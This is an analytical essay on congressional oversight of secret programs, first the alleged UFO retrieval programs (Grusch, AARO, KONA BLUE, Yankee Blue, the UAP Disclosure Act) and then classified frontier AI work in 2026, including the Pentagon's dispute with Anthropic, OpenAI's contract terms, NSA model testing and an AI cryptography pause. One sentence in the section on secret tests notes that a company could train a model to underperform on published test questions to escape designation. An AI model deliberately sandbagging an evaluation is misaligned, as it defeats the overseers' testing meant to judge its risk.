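Grusch can speak from experience about the assignment, the conversations and the refusal. He also said that many of his sources had shared evidence with him, including photographs and official documents. But when Representative Eric Burlison asked whether he had seen the spacecraft or the bodies, Grusch said he hadn't seen them himself. His prepared statement described his testimony as "the facts as I have been told them", but under questioning he said without that qualification that "biologics" had come with some of the recovered craft.

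The refusal to give Grusch access is the most interesting part of his firsthand evidence, because it may mean that some real program lay behind the story. But the Pentagon routinely keeps cleared people out of SAPs, and a refusal doesn't show what a program contains. Grusch also doesn't say in his statement who refused him or what that person said. The wording matters because "there is no such program" would be very different evidence from "you have no need to know."

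The oath gives Congress some protection against lies, since lying under oath can be prosecuted, but little against an honest witness whose sources are wrong.

### Hearings, complaints and closed briefings

CBS News reported that Grusch testified before the House Oversight Committee's national security subcommittee. The subcommittee could not easily check his story, because House Oversight is neither a defense nor an intelligence committee and its members have no automatic access to any special access program. They could take his testimony on the record and attract attention, but they needed the Pentagon's approval to examine a program.

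Later hearings had the same limits. At one in November 2024, Representative Nancy Mace submitted a report about an alleged program called "Immaculate Constellation". The report is listed in the index of documents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* transcript, which makes it easier to find but doesn't authenticate it. In September 2025, a House task force on declassification questioned more witnesses about AARO's openness and the protection of whistleblowers, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2025). *Congressional Leaders Demand UFO Transparency, Whistleblower Protections* (Curl, 2026) reported that by June 2026, after three years of hearings, Representative Jared Moskowitz was saying "I know we're being lied to" while admitting that he didn't know the full truth.

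Grusch's complaint to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community was potentially more useful, because an inspector general can demand records that most legislators can't. He filed it as an "urgent concern", a type of complaint that goes to the intelligence committees if the Inspector General decides it appears credible. That decision means the complaint deserves attention, and doesn't require proof that the program exists. No finding on whether it exists seems to have become public. Access lists can also keep information from inspectors general. The NSA's inspector general waited ten months to learn about Stellar Wind.

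Witnesses also spoke privately to legislators and their staff, who referred some of them to AARO. The office put these people in the top tier of its interview list, sent Congress quarterly reports and briefed it twice a year. Congress thus relied largely on AARO, a Pentagon office, to check whether the Pentagon was hiding something.

In the final defense bill for fiscal year 2026, Congress has since required briefings on military intercepts of UAP, according to DefenseScoop (2025). AARO also had to account for the classification guides that affect UAP reports. That accounting should help legislators see why officials withhold a particular video, but it is less likely to expose a program whose managers never sent AARO any reports.

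### Secrecy agreements and money

People who have signed a SAP nondisclosure agreement may worry that talking to investigators will cost them their clearance or put them in prison. Jordan Flowers of the Disclosure Foundation, a group that supports such witnesses, says the law already protects people who share UAP information with AARO, whatever agreements they have signed.

*Pentagon offers new 'targeted legal relief' for UAP whistleblowers* (Vincent, 2026) describes a formal waiver that the Pentagon added in September 2026. The waiver overrides the civil and administrative penalties in nondisclosure and SAP agreements for people who talk to the team behind PURSUE, President Donald Trump's project to collect government UAP records and consider them for release. It covers only conversations with that team, so a former contractor could use it to tell the executive branch, but not Congress,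 about a program hidden from lawmakers. The Pentagon didn't identify the team's members when a reporter asked.

Waiving witnesses' secrecy obligations can help congressional auditors, as it did in the Roswell inquiry. In 1993 Representative Steven Schiff asked about the debris that the military had recovered near Roswell, New Mexico, in 1947, and GAO looked for the records. The Air Force searched its archives in support of the audit, and its secretary, Sheila Widnall, released witnesses from any security obligations that might have kept them from talking. The Air Force concluded that the debris matched a balloon from Project Mogul, which was classified in 1947.

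In December 2023 Congress also barred intelligence agencies from spending that year's authorized funds on UAP work under special access limits unless the Director of National Intelligence had described the work to the committees and congressional leaders. A broader bar on unreported CAPs followed a year later, but it doesn't cover older programs, so it wouldn't apply to one that had been running since the 1940s.

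Managers who had broken the reporting laws for decades would probably not stop because of another law. But a budget officer who refused to approve the payments could become the firsthand witness Congress lacks.

### AARO's search

In December 2022 Congress told AARO to write a history of the government's involvement with UAP since 1945. The office interviewed about 30 people, studied roughly two dozen earlier investigations, and searched classified and public archives. It published the first volume in March 2024.

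When witnesses named or described a program, AARO worked with the offices that control special access at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security to look for one that matched in time and place. It found many of the programs, companies and people that witnesses had mentioned, but nothing involving alien technology. Some of the alleged programs didn't exist, and others were real secret programs that the witnesses had misunderstood. None of the witnesses had firsthand knowledge of the programs they linked to UAP. Only one had access to any of the real programs, and that witness had seen just part of it.

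A few cases show how such mistakes can happen:

- One witness said that a former officer had described touching an alien craft. The officer denied it, but told AARO that he had once touched an F-117 and might have mentioned that.
- Another had heard that "aliens" were watching a materials test at a military base. A test unit at the base had a nickname with alien connotations.
- The same witness had seen an object flying strangely at a military site in the 1990s. The time, the place and the object's behavior closely matched tests of something protected by a SAP.

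The last match is good evidence because the witness gave AARO details it could compare with records. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the report doesn't identify the program.

AARO also tested a piece of metal that a private group believed had come from a crashed spacecraft. The metal was a terrestrial alloy, mostly magnesium. A company had earlier made a copy of it at the place where a witness said he had discussed moving crash material. AARO concluded that people had almost certainly mistaken this work for reverse engineering.

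Executives and chief technology officers from the companies that witnesses named all denied having alien technology. Their denials are weaker evidence than the laboratory tests, because a company with such a program would deny it too. But they all spoke on the record, so lying would have been risky.

AARO's most useful finding for Congress is that every real program the witnesses named had been properly reported to the defense or intelligence committees. According to The Debrief, AARO sent Congress a classified version of the report. If that version names the programs, the committees could check the finding against the notices in their own files. The public record doesn't show whether anyone has done this.

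### KONA BLUE and a real program on paper

Several witnesses told AARO about KONA BLUE, which they believed was a secret Homeland Security compartment for hiding recovered craft and "non-human biologics". AARO found that KONA BLUE was a proposal, written by people who wanted to collect such things and thought other agencies were hiding them.

The idea grew out of a Defense Intelligence Agency program that Senator Harry Reid had promoted and Congress had funded with $22 million. Its official purpose was to study future aerospace technology, but the contractor also investigated UFOs and reports of "shadow figures" at a property in Utah. In June 2009 Reid asked the Pentagon to make the program a SAP. James Clapper, then the department's top intelligence official, advised that this wasn't justified, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense refused.

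After the Defense Intelligence Agency ended the program in 2012, its supporters took a new version to Homeland Security. Reid and Senator Joseph Lieberman asked the department to establish it and promised more money. Homeland Security formally requested a "prospective" SAP, but its leaders later rejected the plan. The new program never started and never collected any craft or bodies.

The paperwork included a code name, a request for special access and plans for storing alien technology. The supporters had written those plans because they assumed the technology existed, but an official who saw only part of the file could have taken it as confirmation.

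The Pentagon and Homeland Security both turned down requests backed by powerful senators, which is mildly encouraging about the approval process. But Congress as a whole got no notice of KONA BLUE at the time, because the reporting rules applied only to established special access programs. The Deputy Secretary of Defense notified Congress much later, after AARO had identified the proposal.

A different case came closer to what Grusch described. In 2021, officials expanded an existing CAP to include reverse-engineering UAP, without sufficient justification. The program never recovered or reverse-engineered anything, and officials eventually closed it. Congress received notice, according to AARO. Someone told in 2021 that an intelligence program had permission to reverse-engineer UAP would have heard a true claim, even though the program had nothing to work on.

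AARO doesn't say whether Grusch's sources were thinking of this program. It identifies its witnesses only by number, so readers can't match its findings to his claims. His account also concerns a program that had already run for decades. But AARO found that some of the people making the wider allegations had helped persuade officials to expand the CAP, and that many of them had ties to Reid's program. AARO attributes much of the modern story to "circular reporting", in which members of a small group repeat one another's claims until they seem to come from independent sources.

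### Can a Pentagon office check the Pentagon?

Critics object that AARO answers to the leaders of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies it was investigating. The Debrief also argued that the law required a history of UAP in government records, but that AARO had mostly summarized earlier investigations. Grusch has said that AARO lacked access to the programs he meant, according to *AARO Historical Record Report Vol. 1* on UAP Investigations, an anonymous website.

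AARO answers that all the organizations gave it "full, unrestricted access". Both this and Grusch's objection could be correct. If AARO asked the special access offices about a program and they opened every file they had, it would have had full access to everything on their lists but still wouldn't have seen a program that someone had kept off them. Such an omission is plausible because the principal deputy to the Director of National Intelligence can exempt a CAP from the registry, and the Pentagon's contract auditors couldn't guarantee that they knew about every SAP.

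AARO did report some things that the agencies had reason to hide, including the unjustified expansion of the CAP, which an office that wanted only to protect its superiors could have left out. An independent investigator would have much the same difficulty with the lists unless it could also search budgets, contracts and buildings.

The work also remains unfinished. The second volume was due around June 2024, according to The Debrief. *Pentagon seeks access to vast private UFO records collection* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September 2026 AARO was still seeking records from a private collection, especially those from before 1990.

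### Briefings about a program that didn't exist

AARO also left out of its public report a finding that, for decades, some new commanders of the Air Force's most secret programs had received false briefings about alien technology, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* (2025). Briefers handed each commander a picture of what looked like a flying saucer, said that the commander's program, "Yankee Blue", was trying to copy it, and told them never to mention it again. One frightened former officer told investigators that his briefers had warned him he could be jailed or executed for talking.

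Many of these officers never learned that the briefing was fake. An official told Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, that the practice had involved "hundreds and hundreds of people" who had signed nondisclosure agreements. The Secretary of Defense's office ordered the practice to stop in the spring of 2023. Investigators still didn't know whether it had been a prank, a loyalty test or a more deliberate deception.

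The Journal based its account on interviews with two dozen current and former officials, scientists and contractors, along with thousands of pages of documents and other records. The Pentagon confirmed that AARO had found fake program materials about extraterrestrials and had briefed lawmakers on them. It said the public report didn't mention them because the investigation was incomplete, and promised to cover them in the second volume. But the Air Force had also asked AARO to hold the finding back, and the Journal concluded that the Pentagon had left out key facts partly to avoid embarrassment.

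Not everyone believes the story. Air Force investigators said they had no records of Yankee Blue, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents. Sentinel News' *Backlash against the Wall Street Journal as prominent figures speak out* reports that Ryan Graves, who runs an aviation safety group, objected that pranks don't explain what pilots keep seeing. Graves is right about the pilots, but the false briefings could still explain why some officers believed in a secret program. The missing Air Force records are weak evidence against the story, because people who play such tricks may not file reports about them. The Pentagon's confirmation makes it fairly certain that fake materials existed, but it's much less certain how many people they fooled.

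The omission makes one passage of AARO's report look evasive. AARO reported finding no "authentic" UAP nondisclosure agreement and no evidence of death threats, beyond the standard warning about the espionage laws. An agreement for a fake program isn't authentic, so the statement about agreements may have been literally true. But readers would have understood the witnesses much better if AARO had told them that officers had signed secrecy agreements for an alien program that didn't exist.

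The false briefings make even firsthand testimony less reliable, because an honest officer could remember a code name, a formal briefing and a signed agreement for a program that never existed. They also weaken an argument skeptics often make, that so many people couldn't have kept such a secret for so long. If the Journal is right, hundreds of officers kept quiet about Yankee Blue for decades, and the country's top intelligence official was stunned to hear of it.

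Documents can mislead too. James Lacatski, a Defense Intelligence Agency official who worked on Reid's program, said he had seen what he could "only call forged documents" about UFO programs in classified systems, according to a forum discussion titled *Yankee Blue*. False stories can also be based on real secrets. The Wall Street Journal's *Was It Scrap Metal or an Alien Spacecraft?* reports that a physicist named Davis described a Russian laser copied from a recovered craft, and that AARO found his information concerned a real Russian laser program. AARO thought Russia had probably added the craft to mislead the Americans.

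### The UAP Disclosure Act

In July 2023 senators Chuck Schumer and Mike Rounds proposed taking some of these decisions away from the agencies. Their UAP Disclosure Act was modeled on the 1992 law that opened records on President John F. Kennedy's assassination. It would have created an independent board to review UAP records and let the government take UAP material from private contractors by eminent domain, the power it normally uses to acquire land for roads.

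The Senate passed the proposal as part of the annual defense bill. That December, House and Senate negotiators removed the board and the eminent domain power, leaving mainly a records collection at the National Archives, according to Exopolitik's *Legislation*, an enthusiast's timeline. Agencies therefore kept most of the control over what they released. Attempts to restore the board through the next two years' defense bills failed.

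The House adopted a new version on July 22, 2026. According to Rep. Eric Burlison's office, the board would need Senate confirmation and could issue subpoenas (*House Adopts Burlison Amendment Establishing UAP Disclosure Framework*, 2026). The text Burlison submitted in June called for a nine-member board and gave agencies 300 days to review their records (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). To delay a release, officials would need clear and convincing evidence that it would do serious harm. Records would become public after 25 years unless the President certified that the harm still outweighed the public interest.

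This is a much stronger law than the one Congress passed in 2023, but each agency would still decide which of its records concern UAP. An office would have to show the board any record it was unsure about, but this rule wouldn't cover managers who had deliberately hidden a program, because they would know what their records were. The board could subpoena them only if it knew whom to ask. The board might also miss records that would disprove a claim. If a witness had really seen a secret aircraft, the Air Force would file the test logs under the aircraft's name and probably wouldn't think of them as UAP records.

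The Act's prospects are unclear. The House passed the whole defense bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), so the margin is little indication of support for the UAP amendment. As of November 29, the Senate hadn't debated the amendment, and its fate depended on private negotiations before control of Congress changes in January (Aliens, 2026, *House Passes UFO Disclosure Bill by Four Votes*). The Democrats' 2027 oversight agenda doesn't mention UFOs (Laslo, 2026, *Ask a Pol post-election guide*).

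The administration has been releasing files through PURSUE since mid-May 2026 at the latest. *Congress Demands Pentagon Release Secret UFO Files About Giant Black Triangles* (Charles, 2026) reports that in November members of Congress demanded six reports the administration had withheld. Asking for specific reports works better than asking for everything about UFOs, because an agency can't easily claim to have misunderstood the request. But administration officials still choose what to release, so the files can't show that nothing else exists. Grusch has also tried to get records through the courts, but Aliens reports that a judge in Virginia dismissed his lawsuit.

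### How to tell a hidden program from a mistake

Congress has trouble determining whether the alleged UFO programs exist because its evidence so far would look much the same whether officials had hidden such a program, witnesses had misunderstood a real program, or no program existed.

| What an overseer might find | Officials hid a program | Witnesses misread a real program | There was no program |
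|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere secondhand witnesses | Likely | Likely | Likely if a rumor or fake briefing spread |
| A refusal to read a witness in | Likely | Likely | Possible, if the witness misunderstood the answer |
| No UAP program on the official lists | Likely, if officials kept it off | Likely; the real program appears under its true purpose | Certain, apart from proposals and errors |
| Notices in the committees' files | None, or misleading ones | A notice that describes the real program | None |
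| Spending and contracts | Money that no reported program explains | Money that matches the real program | None |
| An unannounced visit to a named site | Staff, records or material, unless someone moved them | The real program's equipment | Nothing relevant |

The first three rows contain testimony and official denials, which barely help distinguish between the explanations. Financial records and inspections would help much more. A witness who could give a contract number, a building and the names of people on the access list would therefore be useful, even one who knew nothing about aliens.

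More witnesses don't necessarily give Congress more independent sources, since twelve people who describe the same program may all have heard about it from one man. Investigators would need to ask each witness who told them and when, and trace the account back until they reached someone who claimed to have seen the program firsthand.

A search that finds nothing should lower an overseer's confidence that a program exists, but by how much depends on whether the search could have found it. Suppose a Senate staff member thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agency is hiding a SAP on some subject (all the numbers here are invented). If a search would find such a program 80 percent of the time and comes up empty, the chance falls to about 2 percent:

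(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

If the investigators check only lists that the program's managers could have kept it off, they might have a 10 percent chance of finding it. Finding nothing would then lower the staff member's estimate that the program exists from 10 percent to about 9 percent. AARO's work probably falls somewhere between these cases. It tested specific claims well and showed that many were wrong, but its public report gives little sign that it looked for programs nobody had named.

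Congress could order a better search without deciding whether to believe Grusch. It could require the inspectors general to work together, as they did on Stellar Wind, and give GAO a cleared team to trace unexplained spending and visit sites without warning. The committees should also have the witnesses state beforehand what the team should find and where. If the team found nothing at five sites the witnesses had named, a witness could still say that someone had moved the craft each time, but Congress could then reasonably ask for records of those moves.

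## Government records and news reports: classified frontier AI work in 2026

Nobody needs a whistleblower to learn that the US government uses frontier AI for secret work. In 2026 Pentagon officials announced it, a company published parts of its contract, and President Donald Trump signed an order that set up classified tests of AI models. It is much harder to tell whether any of this work is in a special access program (SAP). A news report about "secret AI" could be about any of these activities:

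| Activity | Invented example | Who may know the details |
|---|---|---|
| Running a commercial model on a classified network | A Navy clerk asks a model to summarize Secret maintenance reports | People with the right clearance and a need to know |
| Testing a model for the government | NSA staff measure how well an unreleased model breaks into computers | The testers and the company, under nondisclosure terms |
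| Keeping a standard or a finding secret | The NSA hides the score at which it considers a model dangerous | People with a clearance, or whoever the company chooses if the finding is private |
| Running a SAP | LANTERN's engineers train a model to recognize submarines | Only people on LANTERN's access list |

### How Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Until early 2026 it had the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Defense staff liked its Claude Gov tool because it was easy to use.

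The two sides then disagreed over the terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree, but the company did not agree by the deadline.

Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that he also wrote that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and that Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The military couldn't stop using Claude immediately. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports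 that Hegseth allowed six months for Anthropic to hand over its services to another provider.

The department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk. The panel delayed the decision's effect, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

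The ruling supports limits on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. That is much narrower than Hegseth's post. An aircraft maker could presumably still use Claude to write advertisements for its passenger jets.

The public knows about this dispute because both sides chose to argue openly. If the work had been in a SAP, an Anthropic employee who posted the company's objections online might have lost a clearance or faced prosecution. Another company could have refused similar terms inside a secret program without anyone outside hearing about it.

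### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI published some of the contract's language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department.

The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had resisted. But the models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safety filters, not on devices such as drones. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

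On March 2 the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government buys from companies. OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement.

This is a lot of detail for a classified contract. OpenAI argues that it has better protection than Anthropic had, because its engineers can check what happens instead of relying on a usage policy. This argument is fair for ordinary classified work, but some of the contract's terms are weaker than they look.

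The weapons clause, for example, bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon changed its policy to require less human control, the clause would prohibit less. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies that exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. But the published language gives a date for only one of these, the January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. A government lawyer could read "applicable law" to mean whatever law is in force when the model is used. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle this.

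The surveillance clause also depends on legal interpretation. It lists the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act among the laws the Pentagon must follow, but in 2001 John Yoo wrote in a secret opinion that the President could conduct surveillance outside that act, and the lawyers who might have corrected him couldn't read it. In a program with a short access list, the few lawyers on the list decide what counts as lawful.

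The promise to keep OpenAI's safety researchers involved would also be hard to keep in a SAP. If LANTERN's engineers used the model to design the sensor, a cleared OpenAI researcher couldn't see their questions without being read in to LANTERN, just as Gary Christle couldn't see the A-12's cost reports. The company's filters could still block requests automatically, but someone has to review what they flag and decide whether the filters are working. OpenAI could make access a condition of the work, but the terms it published don't mention SAPs.

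### Eight companies on the classified networks

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put more companies' AI on its classified networks. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), Impact Level 6 networks handle classified data up to Secret, and Impact Level 7 networks handle Top Secret and other highly sensitive information. Breaking Defense (2026) calls Impact Level 7 a "semi-official term".

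The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) listed all of them except Oracle, which probably joined just after the first announcement. Nvidia mainly makes chips and several of the others mostly sell computing, so the eight companies do not all offer rival chatbots.

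The Pentagon wanted the models to help its staff combine data, understand battlefield conditions and make decisions. It described the permitted use as "lawful operational use", according to DW. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) noted that officials didn't give a schedule, the value of the contracts or the names of the models that would run first. DefenseScoop couldn't find out whether all eight companies already had full authorization to operate on the networks, and Pentagon spokespeople didn't reply when it asked.

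The announcement is good evidence that the Pentagon wants commercial AI on its most secret networks, but weaker evidence about what was running there in May.

A network's classification level doesn't show that any of the work on it was in a special access program (SAP), because the level doesn't depend on access lists. A SAP can protect information that is only Secret, and a Top Secret network can carry plenty of work that isn't in any SAP.

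The agreements probably make it easier to use AI in a SAP. LANTERN's program manager would once have had to find a company with cleared staff and a version of its model that met the Pentagon's security rules. Several companies should soon have both. If one of them then adapted its model for LANTERN, readers could not tell from the May announcement.

### Voluntary tests with a secret threshold

The government had been examining some unfinished models for years, which is different from using finished ones on a secret network. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. These agreements are with a civilian office, and the department announced them publicly.

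The NSA gained a formal role on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments 60 days, until August 1, to set up two things.

One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. After consulting White House and other officials, the NSA's director uses it to decide whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly why its model qualified.

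The other was a voluntary framework for companies. A developer can:

- ask whether a model it is still building would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order protects the companies' secrets as well as the government's. Officials who get access to a model must follow rules on confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual property. That part of the order does not authorize a compulsory license or permit for new models.

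The NSA has decent reasons to keep the tests secret. If it published its questions, a company could train a model to do badly on them and escape the designation. The questions might also reveal which kinds of attack the agency considers hardest, or which it can already carry out. But outside researchers can't tell whether a secret test measures what it should, and the order doesn't require anyone to report the results to Congress or the public. The tests also cover only cyber skills, so a model could pass them and still be dangerous in some other way.

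The framework also depends heavily on release dates, but companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else gets them. The cryptographic weaknesses that alarmed the NSA in late 2026 came from unreleased models. If a company kept a model for its own researchers for a year, there would be no planned release date to count back 30 days from. The model could still be assessed during development, but only if the company asked for it.

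In September, six companies also made voluntary safety commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton later cited the accord when he called on the companies to act responsibly.

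### Is the voluntary system really voluntary?

In June, the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but argued that it created significant machinery for government review. A December report, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), suggests that this review already goes further than the order describes. It says that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime but approves of it as "smart, proactive thinking".

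If he is right, companies need the government's approval in practice even though the order created no permit. That wouldn't contradict the order, which states only that its own section doesn't authorize a permit. An official could still call a chief executive and ask for a delay, and a company that wants government contracts, or has just watched the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic, may find it hard to refuse.

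VandeHei names no sources for this claim and doesn't identify the models or the companies. He had spent the week talking to people in Washington and San Francisco, so the claim is more than a rumor, but outsiders can't check it. The meaning of "rejected" is also unclear, because there is no formal application process. For example, a company might have delayed a model for its own reasons and told officials that they had persuaded it to do so.

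Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported in October that Trump had chosen Clayton to lead a new AI task force. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which has most of the government's experts on this kind of testing. He leads the administration's work on AI and is also one of the two people who can create a controlled access program (CAP), so he could place AI work in one. The reports on his appointment contain no evidence that he has done so.

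If officials persuade a company to withhold a model, the company still has it, and an agency that had tested it might want to keep using it. VandeHei doesn't report that this has happened, but it would be one of the easier ways to start a secret program, because someone else would already have paid to train the model.

### The cryptography findings

The best-documented secret of 2026 began in the companies, and there is no sign that it started as government work at all.

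In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two attacks that its researchers found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a cipher that protects a large share of the world's data. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep them secret.

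Anthropic and OpenAI later made more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, each discovered that part of the internet's cryptography was weaker than people had believed. They told the government, and according to VandeHei, the private discussions had been going on since the summer. Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. The companies told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

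The public heard about this on December 2, in two statements that were hard to reconcile. In one, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In the other, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both could be true, because a flaw might endanger files that have to stay secret for decades without putting bank accounts at immediate risk. Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply.

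On December 5 the two companies tried to calm people with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The government's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, were unaffected. The companies had restricted access to the findings. They did not name an algorithm, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

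They also said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They didn't mention a pause in their research, but several news organizations reported one. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google had almost stopped its work in November. One source said Anthropic had been holding off since October.

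VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Anthropic announced on November 30 that unreleased models had found another theoretical attack, this time on encryption standards built for the quantum era. If Anthropic did stop in October, either that research came earlier or the pause didn't cover it.

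The request itself is fairly well supported. Reuters, Axios and *The New York Times* all reported it, although they may have shared some sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the subject on a podcast that weekend. He didn't confirm a pause, but he said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

The case also shows that the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic is weak evidence of what secret dealings the company has with the government. The NSA is part of the Pentagon. Less than three months after an appeals court upheld the ban, Anthropic publicly described working closely with officials on findings from its unreleased models.

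### From private findings to government secrets

The NSA may want more control than it has had. It has sent the companies proposed rules, according to Reuters's sources. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, the NSA would see any important finding first, and the companies would limit what their customers could discover. Reuters couldn't determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or how anyone would enforce them.

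Such a rule would be unusual. The government often requires clearances for private employees who work on its own secrets, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. In the 1990s it tried, and eventually failed, to control the use and export of strong encryption programs.

It would also raise a legal problem, because the 2009 order lets the government classify only information that it owns, controls, produces or commissions. Anthropic's researchers made their discovery on Anthropic's computers, at Anthropic's expense. Giving them clearances wouldn't change who owns the result, but a contract might, if it gave the NSA control over what they found. An authorized official could then classify the findings and, after determining that exceptional protection was necessary, place them in a SAP or a CAP. This seems the most direct route from a company's own AI research to a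 secret government program, but none of the reports shows that anyone has taken it.

Officials have good reasons to be careful. Naming the weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look before anyone had replaced it. Some intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work, and the companies are responsible for their own security. The coordination seems to have had some practical benefit too. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. They had expected this to take several more years.

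The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming confined to two companies and a few officials. They could start protecting themselves in the autumn, while a hospital or a small bank did not know it needed to hurry. Most organizations still can't tell which of their systems to fix first. The joint statement doesn't reveal whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind bitcoin signatures, for example. Outside cryptographers also have to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat.

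People also disagree about the research itself. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Her argument is good if rivals are close behind, but if they are a year behind, a pause could give defenders a useful head start, as long as people use the time to replace the old systems.

Officials were probably right to withhold the methods. Their long silence is harder to defend, because the NSA eventually advised moving quickly to post-quantum cryptography, and officials could have said so earlier without naming a flaw. But an urgent warning with no explanation would still have given attackers a hint, and the events of December suggest that it might have caused a panic whenever it came.

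The episode shows that a handful of companies and agencies can keep an important AI discovery from the public for months, apparently without needing a SAP. The joint statement and VandeHei's article don't mention whether anyone told Congress. The notification laws cover government programs, so a company that tells the NSA about its own discovery may not trigger them.

### What would count as evidence of an AI SAP

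Executive Order 14409, OpenAI's published terms and the joint statement on cryptography don't mention special access programs (SAPs). The order provides for a classified benchmark, which ordinary classification can protect. The reported rules on code-breaking involve clearances, which don't by themselves give anyone access to a SAP. So these documents describe several kinds of secret AI work, but they are not evidence of a SAP.

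They don't rule out a special access program (SAP) either. The order leaves the departments' existing legal powers unchanged, including the power to create SAPs. The NSA's director cannot create one, but could ask the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence to do so.

Some public records could give a more direct answer if the program were an acknowledged SAP:

- **A job notice.** If a contractor advertised for a machine learning engineer with SAP access, that would suggest AI work in a SAP. But the engineer might only be needed to maintain a search tool, and companies sometimes advertise for contracts they haven't won.
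- **A budget line.** A request for money to put AI models on SAP networks would be better evidence, since an official has to justify it. It would show an intention to buy something, and perhaps roughly how much of it. A broad total would be useless for this purpose. The Pentagon's 2026 request included $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems, according to WinBuzzer, and a large AI program could disappear inside that.
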